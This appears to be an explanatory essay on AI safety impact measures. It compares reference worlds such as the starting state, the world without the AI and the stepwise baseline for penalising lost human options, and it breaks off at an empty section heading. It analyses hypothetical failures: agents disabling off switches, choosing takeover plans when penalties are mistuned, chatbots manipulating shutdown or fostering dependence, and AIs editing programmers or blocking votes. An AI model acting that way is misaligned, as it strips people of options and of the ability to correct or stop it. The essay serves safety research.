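# Measuring humanity's lost options against a world without AI

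## Why a loss of options needs a reference world

Researchers in AI safety have long looked for instructions that would keep a powerful AI system from doing great harm even if its designers gave it the wrong goal. One family of proposals tells the system to preserve options while it pursues its goal, so that people can still change their minds and pursue something else. This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down everything humans value, and nobody can list now what people will want to do later. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who developed some of the methods in this area, described the approach on the podcast AXRP as a minimalistic kind of value alignment.

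A mistake that closes off options is also worse than an ordinary mistake, because correcting the AI afterwards does not restore them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a badly written reward function, the numerical score that a learning system tries to maximize. The designers can quickly rewrite the reward function, but the equipment is still broken.

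The stakes are larger for humanity as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. They can no longer shape important objectives, challenge decisions or revise the arrangements that govern AI. On the paper's account, this is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is extensive and there is no realistic way to reverse it, so more automation alone is not enough.

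An instruction not to reduce humanity's options is incomplete until it specifies what to compare those options with. Suppose a household robot is told simply to keep options plentiful, and the resident is about to eat a sandwich. Once the sandwich is eaten, nobody can pack it for a trip or give it to a neighbor. The robot didn't cause this loss of options, but its instruction still gives it a reason to take the sandwich away. Krakovna used this example on AXRP to show what goes wrong when a measure fails to separate the AI's effects from everything else that happens.

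Societies use up options all the time. A city builds on a meadow, or a parliament signs a treaty that binds its successors. Whether an AI has taken options from people depends on what they could have done otherwise. Judging this requires comparing the actual world with a reference world, known in the technical literature as the "baseline".

### Putting a number on lost options

Options here are what people could still achieve if they tried, across many possible goals. These can include goals nobody holds today, since the point is to protect people who change their minds. Researchers formalize this as attainable utility, the expected success an agent can reach for a given goal from a given situation. A resident's attainable utility for "flowers on the table" is high while the house has a vase and low once the vase breaks.

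Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a general formula that covers several measures of this kind. In slightly different notation:

$$\text{lost options} = \sum_{g} w_g \, f\big(V_g(\text{reference world}) - V_g(\text{actual world})\big)$$

Here $g$ runs over the goals, $V_g$ is the attainable utility for goal $g$, and $w_g$ is its weight. The function $f$ turns each difference into a contribution to the total. A positive difference means the goal would have been easier to achieve in the reference world.

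Suppose the robot has repaired the oven and broken the vase along the way, and take as the reference a day on which it stayed in its cupboard. With invented numbers, the resident's situation in the evening might look like this:

| Goal | Reference world | Actual world | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers on the table | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A roast dinner | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| An evening at the cinema | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

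If every weight is 1 and $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, only the vase contributes and the total is 0.7. This one-sided measure counts only losses of options relative to the reference world. If $f(d) = |d|$, the new oven contributes as well and the total is 1.2. This two-sided measure counts every departure from the reference world, including gains. Leaving out $f$ gives 0.2, because the gain from the oven offsets most of the loss of the vase. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalizing a drop in empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over the future. An agent can destroy one possibility and create another without changing its empowerment.

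The case for two-sided measures comes mostly from considering the AI's own abilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that penalizing absolute change helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve specific capabilities. In one of the simulations by Krakovna and colleagues, agents under one-sided penalties disabled their own off switch, while agents under two-sided penalties left it alone. The same paper acknowledges that a two-sided penalty can get in the way of desirable change. This drawback seems too serious when the measure is applied to humanity's options. A vaccine that lets millions of people do things they couldn't do before would count as a departure, just as an epidemic would. The instruction under discussion forbids reductions, so the natural reading is a one-sided measure.

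Choosing the weights involves a good deal of judgment that is easy to miss. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, orders situations without them. On his ordering, one situation gives a person at least as much power as another if the person can do at least as well in it for every possible goal. Any sensible measure of power will agree with this ordering whenever it ranks two situations, but often it can't rank them. Oberman's example is a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can go anywhere. The robot's day is another such case, better for dinner and worse for flowers. Ranking these cases requires weights, or some other way to compare gains on some goals with losses on others.

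The AI's objective is then the reward for the task minus a penalty, which is this total multiplied by a constant. A flat prohibition would be too rigid, since (in an example from Krakovna and colleagues) nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a penalty of the right size, the reward for the omelette outweighs the lost eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the lost vase. The right size is found by trial, and Krakovna suggested on AXRP starting with a penalty so heavy that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent starts to do something useful.

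This arithmetic depends on the middle column, which gives the values for the reference world. Suppose the cat knocks the vase off the shelf on the day the robot stays in its cupboard. The value for flowers in the reference world then falls to 0.2, and the difference falls to zero. The robot has still smashed the vase, but by a one-sided measure the resident has lost nothing.

### Whose options

The formula works for anybody's attainable utility, and the best-known methods use the AI's own. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how much harder each possible state of the environment has become for the agent to reach, averaged over all states. Turner and colleagues propose attainable utility preservation, which protects the agent's ability to do well on a set of auxiliary reward functions. They found that even random auxiliary rewards, which carry no information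 about what the designers want, produced conservative and effective behavior.

This can work because the robot's options and the resident's overlap. A broken vase is no use to either of them. But the overlap is a coincidence of the setting. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call these measures "indexical" because they are tied to one particular agent. They point out that if the penalty is meant to stop the agent from increasing its abilities, the agent can get around it by building a second system, outside its control, whose abilities aren't penalized. This loophole doesn't apply to a penalty on decreases.

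A more basic problem for humanity is that a robot's options can stay the same while people lose theirs. If the robot changes the locks and keeps the only key, it can still reach every room, so a measure of its own options shows no loss even though the resident is shut out of the house. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state may remain accessible only because somebody else can bring it about. The paper instead measures how strongly a bystander's own actions affect what happens later. It compares the result under a trained assistant with the result under a reference assistant, so even a measure built directly around people is a difference from some reference. Across the simulated environments, between 27 and 96 percent of layouts, depending on the conditions, showed a bystander losing influence to an assistant that was only trying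 to help someone else.

From here on, "options" means people's options. Two related papers show what counting them involves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, then has to aggregate it across individuals and over time, which requires a further set of weights. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) takes into account what people know about the AI's actions and what they expect of one another. That seems right, since an unlocked door is of little use to someone who believes it is locked.

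Measuring what people could achieve also requires an assumption about the AI. One can take its behavior as given and ask how well people would do around it. Oberman defines a person's power more strictly, as what the person could guarantee whatever the AI advised. If a well-behaved robot holds the only key, the resident has many options under the first definition and very few under Oberman's.

### Three candidates for the reference

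The simplest reference is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI was switched on. It requires a record of that state but no prediction. However, every later change counts against the AI, whoever caused it. The sandwich was on the counter when the robot started work, so the robot has a reason to hide it from the resident. Preventing changes the AI did not cause, to keep the world close to the reference, is called interference. Naiff and Goel set the starting state aside for this reason, as too stagnant for the real world. In a remark relayed by the host of AXRP, Krakovna warned that an agent with this incentive might even try to take control of its surroundings, so that nothing in them changes and people cannot use up any options.

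A better candidate is the world in which the AI never acted. The resident eats the sandwich in that world too, so the robot has nothing to gain by hiding it. But this reference world can cause a subtler problem. Suppose the robot is rewarded for rescuing a vase that is sliding off a tilted shelf, and it sets the vase safely on the table. The vase breaks in the reference world, so a two-sided measure counts the intact vase as a departure. Once the robot has its reward, it has a reason to put the vase back on the shelf and let it fall. Undoing the results of the AI's own useful work in order to return to the reference is called offsetting. A one-sided measure of people's options removes most of this incentive, because an intact vase prevents very few goals, such as making a mosaic from the shards. Krakovna's own remedy, which she described on AXRP, was to reward the robot for every moment the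 vase is intact instead of once for the rescue. Some undoing is good, however. If the robot opens the front door to go shopping, it should shut it again, and a reference world in which the door stayed shut gives it a reason to.

The stepwise reference is what would happen if the AI did nothing from now on. Because it is reset at every step, it avoids both incentives. Once the vase is on the table, doing nothing leaves it there, so the robot gains nothing by smashing it. The robot also has no incentive to interfere with the sandwich. To catch delayed effects, the measure has to compare projected futures. If the robot is about to place a vase on the tilted shelf, the vase breaks in the future where the robot does so and then stops, but not in the one where it stops immediately. But the stepwise reference takes the robot's past actions as given. After the robot opens the front door, doing nothing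 leaves the door open, so the measure provides no incentive to close it and may even penalize closing it. Krakovna and colleagues favored a variant of this reference in the revised version of their paper, which credits the idea to Turner and colleagues. By the time of the AXRP interview, Krakovna had changed her mind and thought there might be no elegant answer.

### From a household to a civilization

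If a robot works for one afternoon, it is easy to picture the world in which it never acted, which is the same house with the oven still out of order. After ten years that world is harder to picture, because without the robot the resident might have learned to cook, hired help, or moved away. Krakovna said on AXRP that this problem affects any agent that acts continuously. The world in which it did nothing becomes more and more different from the actual one, until the comparison hardly seems relevant. Oberman faces the same problem with a single person and an AI that only gives advice. His index of disempowerment takes what the person, as they were at the outset, could have attained with no AI and subtracts what they actually attain. He lists it as a limitation that this standard stays fixed forever while unassisted skills fade from disuse. For example, someone who has followed turn-by-turn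 directions for a year may no longer be able to find the route alone. With billions of people, and institutions that have reorganized themselves around AI, it is unclear whether a world that has gone without AI for several decades is definite enough to serve as a reference, and whether anyone could estimate what people would be able to do in it.

Another difficulty is that a reference world is only a prediction of what would have happened, and some of that may be terrible. Switching off one AI does not switch off its rivals, nor does it stop a pandemic or a war that the AI would have prevented. If people in the reference world lose nearly all their options to a rival system in its third year, a one-sided measure will count almost nothing the first AI does to them afterwards as a loss. We therefore have to decide which AIs the reference world should leave out, and what an AI may do to people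 who would otherwise have faced a catastrophe.

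## The case for comparing with a world where the AI was never switched on

It seems unfair to blame an AI for the loss of an option that people would have lost anyway. We can avoid this by comparing the actual world with the world without this AI, in which one particular AI never runs and everything else goes on. A binding treaty that a parliament signs in both worlds then doesn't count as a loss, but one it signs only because the AI deceived the negotiators does. Comparing with the starting state can't distinguish these cases, because the treaty is new in both. Under the comparison with the world without this AI, losses the AI caused earlier also still count, which is why the robot had a reason to shut the front door again.

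### A switch that might fail

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gave this comparison an early mathematical form. Armstrong and Levinstein worried about goals such as "cure this person's cancer", which an AI could technically achieve by killing the patient. They proposed keeping the world close to what it would have been without the AI, instead of listing everything the AI must not do.

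The first step is to turn "without the AI" into a definite event. The AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire, and the wire runs through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal arrives, and not-X is the event that it doesn't. The reference is the probability distribution over possible worlds given not-X. The designers want to use their AI, so X should be almost certain, but a probability conditional on not-X still makes sense as long as not-X could happen.

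With this device, the two worlds share their whole history up to a random event in a wire, so nobody has to imagine designers who decided against building the AI and who would probably have differed from the real ones in other ways too. But Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that if the AI fails to start, people will probably try again, and the reference world will soon contain the AI after all. They suggest designing the AI to ignore such later attempts, and leave the details to other work.

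They then give the AI the objective

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the score for the task, $R$ is a penalty for changing the world, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The task score has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach, so the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous success.

Defining $R$ is harder because, at the level of individual particles, every world in which the AI runs differs from every world in which it doesn't. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe worlds coarsely, using a long list of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values on every variable count as the same. The list has to leave out anything tied directly to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity use, but it can include the electricity use of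 a whole county. They hope that with millions or billions of variables, an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI only has to estimate how its plans would affect the variables, so nobody needs to measure them.

If $V$ stands for one complete set of values, the penalty is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any such set:

$$R = \max_{V} \big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \text{not-}X)\big|$$

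In an example with two variables and invented probabilities, the AI can choose a careful plan or one that takes over a good deal of industry.

| Stock exchange | County electricity use | AI never starts | Careful plan | Takeover plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | Normal | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Down | Normal | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Up | High | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Down | High | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

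The largest gap is 0.01 for the careful plan and 0.40 for the takeover. Suppose the careful plan scores 0.90 on the task, the takeover scores 0.99, and doing nothing scores 0 with no penalty. With $\mu = 1$, the careful plan scores 0.89 after the penalty and the takeover scores 0.59. The careful plan scores highest for any $\mu$ between about 0.23 and 90. The AI chooses the takeover if $\mu$ is below that range and does nothing if $\mu$ is above it.

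The range can also vanish. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news of anything the AI does might spread and affect economic policy or the development of AI. Suppose this raises the careful plan's largest gap to 0.38. As the designers lower $\mu$ from a high value, the AI does nothing until $\mu$ reaches about 2.5, and then goes straight to the takeover without ever choosing the careful plan. This is a serious problem for the tuning procedure that Krakovna suggested on AXRP, which relies on the first useful behavior being safe.

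One response is to rank values instead of trading them off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which is about agents that accept correction and shutdown, ranks five separate values in a strict order of priority. One of them is low impact, in the form of an extended version of attainable utility preservation. Ranking low impact above the task would prevent the jump to a takeover, but it could also stop the AI from having any of the impact the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

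The formula for $R$ is good at detecting an AI that forces the world into one particular state, but poor at detecting one that moves it somewhere else without much precision. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up with any of a million sets of values, and that the AI's plan makes it equally likely to end up with any of a million different ones. Every possible outcome has changed, yet the largest gap in probability is one in a million. Adding up all the gaps would solve this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the formula.

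Using probabilities clearly helps when small causes have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, they vote for the candidate who wins by one vote. The AI changed who governs, but nobody could have predicted this from the menu, so the probabilities hardly change and the penalty is small.

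They also propose defining low impact as being hard to detect. If no trace remains of some inhabitant of nineteenth-century London, that person's impact was probably small. For an AI, one could imagine giving an ideal reasoner random pieces of data about the world fifty years later, until the evidence favors X over not-X, or the reverse, by more than ten to one. If the AI had rebuilt the world, the reasoner would need almost no data. Their formula uses the share of the data the reasoner needs, which is larger for less conspicuous AIs, so a penalty would have to decrease as that share increases.

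Neither version measures people's options. A new vaccine would be easy to detect and would shift many variables, so both versions would register it even if it took no options away. A third version comes closer. It takes a large set of possible goals and checks whether knowing that the AI was switched on would change how well any of them is expected to turn out. Measuring options would also require estimating how well people could do on each goal if they tried.

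### As well off for every goal

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit this step to Turner, one of the researchers behind attainable utility preservation. Turner's condition is called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals $G$ if people can do at least as well on each of them with the AI on as with it off:

$$V_g(\text{AI on}) \ge V_g(\text{AI off}) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G$$

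This is the same as requiring a one-sided measure of lost options to be exactly zero. Like Oberman's ordering, it needs no weights, but somebody still has to choose the set of goals. For example, the set must exclude the goal "no AI is ever switched on", because every AI obstructs it.

A small game shows how demanding the condition is. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If it stays off, the person can choose only donuts or dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and the person has no further say. In the table, 1 means that a person with the goal on the left achieves it. In the last column, which isn't part of the original game, the AI makes pancakes available and lets the person choose.

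| Goal | AI off | AI chooses pancakes | AI chooses dogs | AI lets the person choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Donuts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An AI that chooses pancakes helps people who want pancakes and obstructs everyone else. Choosing dogs instead obstructs people who want donuts. If the AI's choice doesn't depend on what the person wants, it must obstruct someone. Only the last column is at least as good as the first in every row.

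With more goals, the columns become a graph that Turner calls the attainable utility landscape. The goals lie along the horizontal axis, and the height of the line shows how well people could do on each. Without the AI, the line might be fairly level, since people can make some progress on most things if they try. An AI that turns everything into paperclips produces an enormous spike at "paperclips" and a line close to zero everywhere else. An AI that gave people a lot of money and then switched itself off would raise the line almost everywhere.

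The landscape also shows why it isn't enough for an AI to serve people's current values. Under a dictator who shared all of those values, the line would be high at people's current values but low at most of the goals they might adopt later.

Carey and Everitt connect non-obstruction to shutdown. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It might manipulate the person's decision to stop, or ignore that decision and open a new chat window. They call an AI obedient if it is certain to shut down when asked. They call a person vigilant if the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they expect to do better if the AI shuts down. To test for non-obstruction, they change the person's values and responses to the AI, then compare the outcome with shutting down. They prove that obedient AIs that ensure the person is vigilant, and only those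 AIs, pass this test for every change that preserves vigilance.

This comparison makes a condition about many possible goals much more concrete. It also distinguishes obedience from good guessing. A chatbot could work out what a person wants and shut down at the right moments while disregarding their instructions. But if the person's values changed so that they just wanted to be obeyed, the chatbot would leave them worse off than shutdown would.

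Carey and Everitt compare continuing with shutting down, and by then the AI has already acted. As they point out, an AI can pass this test by making itself indispensable. Suppose a person's attainable utility for good company was 0.8 before a chatbot arrived. The chatbot discourages other friendships, and after a year the value is 0.5 with the chatbot and would be 0.2 if it shut down. The chatbot looks helpful compared with shutdown, but the value is 0.3 lower than if it had never run.

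Carey and Everitt close this loophole by also requiring that shutting the AI down never leave the person below a neutral level of utility. Comparing with the world without this AI closes it more naturally, because the old friendships still exist there and nobody has to decide what counts as neutral. This seems to me the best argument for starting the comparison from before the AI was switched on.

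### When people would have made a mistake anyway

Non-obstruction looks most attractive if the landscape without the AI is fairly level, but critics have objected that it probably isn't. People are likely to get powerful technology anyway, and they may use it to pursue something too narrow. Suppose that, without the AI, they would hastily rebuild civilization around 1980s hairstyles and find out too late that they wanted something else. The landscape then already has a spike at "1980s hairstyles". A non-obstructive AI must leave people at least as well off for that goal, so it can't steer them toward a future that is slightly worse for hairstyles and far better for everything else, and it might even have to help make the mistake permanent.

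The same problem can arise with simple advice. Suppose people can't yet tell whether they want P or Q. Their current plan gives 1.00 for Q and 0.40 for P, and the AI knows of another plan that gives 0.99 for Q and 0.95 for P. Almost anyone would want to hear about it. But if telling people would lead them to switch, it would lower what they attain for Q from 1.00 to 0.99, so under strict non-obstruction the AI must keep quiet.

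Allowing a margin helps. If the AI only has to preserve 98 percent of what people could have attained for each goal, it can mention the second plan. It can also give people time to think before they commit to anything, as long as the delay reduces what they could attain for any goal by less than 2 percent. A graded penalty works similarly, since the value of a useful task easily outweighs a loss of 0.01. Neither helps when avoiding a mistake requires a large sacrifice on some goal, and it isn't obvious how large a margin would be safe.

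Another reply is that non-obstruction was meant to explain what people want from an AI that accepts correction, not to help the AI choose its actions. This is a fair defense of the concept, but it helps less here because an instruction not to reduce humanity's options is supposed to guide what the AI does.

A related difficulty is deciding how competent to assume people are. The landscape represents what people could achieve if they tried, but people who try sometimes fail badly. If the calculation assumes that they will make no serious mistakes, the AI can leave them in a situation where any mistake is fatal, and the measure will show no loss. If it assumes realistic mistakes, some of those mistakes become part of the reference that the AI must match. I still think the second assumption is better, because an AI doesn't protect much if only flawless people could use the options it preserves.

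### The same comparison in medicine

Comparing with what would have happened otherwise is also a familiar way to define harm. On what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this account into a formula. In simplified notation, the expected harm of an action is

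$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; U(\text{default action}) - U(\text{actual action})\big)\big]$$

where $U$ is how well things go for the person. Like the measure of lost options, it is one-sided. Expected benefit is the same formula with the two terms exchanged, and benefit minus harm equals the overall change in expected utility.

Their main example shows that comparing outcomes for each patient before averaging can give a different result from comparing the averages. Half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. The first treatment cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under either treatment, 80 percent survive. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero.

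Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is the same for both treatments, because each raises the probability of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, making the largest gap 0.3. A one-sided measure applied to average attainable utility also doesn't distinguish them, and shows no loss for either. To protect people's options, the measure has to compare each person's situation in the two worlds before adding up the losses. Otherwise an AI could take everything from one person in ten, and gains for the others could offset that loss in the measure.

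Richens and colleagues also show what happens without such a comparison. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a lot of uncertainty. Her AI assistant can resize the investment, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that is merely risk-averse never makes the trade, because resizing or canceling always scores better, and if it is risk-averse enough, it cancels. It treats market swings as if it had caused them, much like the robot that hides the sandwich. An assistant that instead compares the result with Alice's original investment never reduces her expected return.

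They also prove a more general result. Under mild assumptions, any objective that depends only on what actually happens will lead to needless harm in some changed environment, even if the system is retrained there. The proof relies on their definition of harm, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition. But if the definition is accepted, it follows that an AI can't learn to avoid harm from outcomes alone, without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

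Such estimates are feasible in medicine. Richens and colleagues took a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials, and used a dose of zero as the default. They found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90 percent while giving up only 2 percent of the benefit. Researchers can learn a lot about untreated patients from trials, but they have no control group for humanity as a whole.

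The analogy also leaves some choice of reference. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, but for negligence they compare with standard clinical practice. A patient may still be better off after a careless operation than with no surgeon. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) similarly objects that the counterfactual comparative account has no default value for how well things should go. The world without this AI is therefore a natural default if nobody was relying on the AI, but a less obvious one if the AI has taken on a duty of care.

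### Restored death rates and edited programmers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, raises some of the best-known objections to this kind of reference in *Low impact*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in alignment. The entry considers an AI that tries to cure cancer while keeping the world as close as possible to one where it did nothing.

In the world without the AI, more people die each year. So after curing cancer, the AI might kill enough people to bring the death rate back to where it would have been. This is the most extreme form of offsetting. Armstrong and Levinstein's approach can exempt an intended result from the penalty. In one of their examples, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the comparison is restricted to worlds where the recommended stock does best. Without the AI, a random pick would succeed one time in a thousand,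 so a comparison is still possible. But Arbital warns that exempting everything that follows from a success goes too far. If an AI paints cars pink with tiny self-replicating machines, people noticing the color and the machines eating bystanders both follow from the finished job, so both would be exempt.

A one-sided measure of people's options handles both examples fairly well. Curing a person's cancer lets them do more than before, so it creates no penalty that could be removed by killing anyone. Being eaten takes away all of a person's options, so it counts as a far greater loss than noticing a pink car, which takes away almost none. But as with the two treatments, this works only if the measure counts each person's losses separately.

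The second objection is that the AI's programmers will behave differently once they know that cancer has been cured, so the AI might alter their minds to make them do exactly what they would have done if it had remained inactive. Arbital also imagines an AI spreading across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on the course it would otherwise have taken.

A one-sided measure solves only some of these problems. It removes the AI's reason to make people act as they would have without it, since acting differently isn't a loss of options. It also removes most of the reason to hold the galaxies in place, and it penalizes the AI for using up resources people could have used. But whether it rules out editing the programmers depends on exactly how it is defined. An edit that leaves all their abilities intact but ensures that they never want to try anything new might not reduce their attainable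 utility. To rule out such edits, the measure has to count losing the capacity to change one's mind as a loss in itself.

Comparing with a world without the AI still gives it some reason to control people. Nobody in that world reacts to the AI, so the measure counts every reaction as the AI's effect. Suppose an AI diagnoses illnesses so well that a city votes to close its medical school. Twenty years later, residents can't get a diagnosis without the AI, though they could in the reference world. The measure counts this as a loss, which the AI could prevent by blocking the vote or manipulating the voters. This isn't quite interference, because the AI helped to cause the change, but the difference would matter little to the voters. Blocking the vote would also take away an option, and which loss is larger depends on how the measure weights them.

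So this reference protects the changes people would have made anyway, but it leaves the AI with a motive to resist some of the changes they make because of it. Arbital suggests a more modest use for such a measure that would weaken this motive. The AI could list the largest side effects of a plan and ask its operators about them, instead of minimizing its impact on its own. The city would then learn in advance that its medical school might close, and could decide whether to keep it open.

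## The case for a short or constantly renewed comparison

The world without this AI gets harder to picture the longer the AI has been running. To estimate what a city's residents could do next month if an AI stopped working today, we can start from how the city runs now. A comparison that stays near the present leaves some things out, but we could estimate it.

Any such comparison starts when the two worlds diverge and ends at some later time, and either point can be moved closer to the present. The stepwise reference moves the start, so that the two worlds differ only by the AI's latest action. Turner suggested moving the end by adding a time limit to his non-obstruction condition, which would mean asking what people could achieve within a year, or even a month, before another powerful AI has had time to transform the world. He meant this as a way to think about AI and didn't propose that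 an AI should calculate it.

Chaos is another reason to keep the comparison short. A robot that crosses a room disturbs the air, and in time this can change the weather. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that because of this sensitivity, there may be no penalty light enough to let the AI act but heavy enough to prevent real harm. The stepwise reference has this problem too, since even one action can set off a long chain of changes. A time limit should help more, because a disturbance has less time to grow.

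### How the stepwise reference works

Let $s$ be the situation after the AI's latest action, and $s'$ the situation if it had done nothing at that moment. At the next step, a new $s'$ branches off from the situation the AI has actually reached. The measure therefore counts each change once, when the AI causes it.

To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare projected futures in which the AI does nothing more, which they call inaction rollouts. They replace the attainable utility $V_g$ for each goal with an average over the whole projection:

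$$RV_g(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_g(s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the situation $k$ steps after $s$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

Suppose the robot puts a vase on a tilted shelf, and the vase falls two steps later. The resident's attainable utility for flowers is 0.9 with the vase and 0.2 without it. Right after the robot's action, the vase is still intact, as it would be if the robot had done nothing, so the direct comparison shows no loss. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted average of attainable utility over time is 0.9 if the robot does nothing and 0.333 if it puts the vase on the shelf, a loss of 0.567.

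The value of $\gamma$ also acts as a soft time limit. If the vase fell after fifty steps instead of two, the loss would be 0.004 with $\gamma = 0.9$, but 0.42 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The original version of the stepwise reference, by Turner and colleagues, compared the two futures at a single later moment, which is easier to compute but misses everything that happens afterward.

### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

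Krakovna and colleagues tested the three candidate references in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. These early experiments used very simple agents, but they show clearly how the choice of reference can change an agent's behavior.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square further after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt, so knocking it off is pure interference. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that breaks at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Each run lasts 20 moves, so the agent has time to offset its action by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the points.

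The table shows average scores for relative reachability, in a version that counts only losses and treats slower access to a state as a loss. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as its designers wanted, and 0 means it took the sushi or let the vase break. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 runs.

| Reference | Sushi | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 (takes the sushi) | High |
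| World where the agent never acts | Near 1 | 0 (puts the vase back) |
| Stepwise reference | Near 1 | High |

The agent with no penalty did fairly well in both gridworlds, so the penalties caused the two zeros. The penalty helped in a third gridworld, where the agent had to push a box out of its way and the shortest route left the box permanently stuck in a corner. The agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with relative reachability, using any of the three references.

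These results are weaker evidence for the stepwise reference than they first appear. When the measure counted only permanent losses, the reference world where the agent never acts also passed both belt tests. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to remove by putting it back. An instruction about humanity's options needs something close to this one-sided measure of permanent losses, and for such a measure the experiments hardly favor either reference.

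The test conditions were also favorable to every method. The agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers tried eight sizes for each penalty and kept the one that scored best by the designers' true preferences. Nobody could tune a penalty on a whole society this way, because a bad setting might do permanent damage before anyone noticed.

Lindner and colleagues describe follow-up work that took attainable utility preservation into more complex environments. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends it to an AI that can't observe the true state of the world and has only beliefs about it. The method takes the AI's current beliefs and works out what it should expect one step later if it does nothing. It then compares these expectations with the AI's beliefs after it has acted:

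$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{do nothing}}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{act}}[u_i]\,\Big|$$

The $u_i$ are $n$ auxiliary goals, such as keeping the off switch within somebody's reach. For example, an AI might want to unplug a cable that it thinks has a 20 percent chance of powering the off switch. If the switch works now, unplugging the cable lowers the expected value of a working switch from 1 to 0.8. The AI is penalized for the risk even if the cable turns out to be unused.

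In this method, "doing nothing" is only a reference for comparison, and the AI can't choose it as an action. The paper suggests that separate monitors could estimate its consequences, which would make it harder for an AI to make itself look better with a bad forecast. The paper also cautions that its results aren't a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Harm that is already under way

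*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which Krakovna later posted under her forum name, Vika (2020), describes a problem that the rollouts don't solve. In its example, an AI is driving a car along a straight road. The car has to accelerate to get anywhere, and then it keeps its speed unless the AI does something. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout predicts the collision, so the AI incurs the penalty for it as soon as it accelerates. From then on, the collision is what happens if the AI does nothing, so the penalty is the same whether it brakes or runs the red light.

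The measure has in effect already counted the death, so the AI has no reason left to prevent it. A one-sided measure at least doesn't penalize braking, as a two-sided one might, but it still gives the AI no reason to brake. The problem arises because each change is counted only once, which also keeps the AI from smashing the vase it has just rescued. Whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect was part of the task's purpose, and the stepwise reference doesn't distinguish these cases.

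In her post, Krakovna's remedy is to go back to comparing against the world where the AI never acted, and to add an ongoing reward for keeping the vase intact, which she also described on AXRP. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks in such rewards. A reward large enough to protect a result may also lead the AI to overlook harm that the result causes. Some tasks never reach a finished state that could be rewarded. And an AI that keeps receiving rewards has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

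The post also offers a compromise, in which the reference renews only when the AI earns a reward for its task. The car's reference would then remain the start of the trip until the car arrived, so braking for the pedestrian would lower the penalty. This suits an AI with occasional, clearly separate successes. But an AI that runs a power grid earns its reward continuously, and its reference would renew either constantly or never.

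### Paying once for a permanent loss

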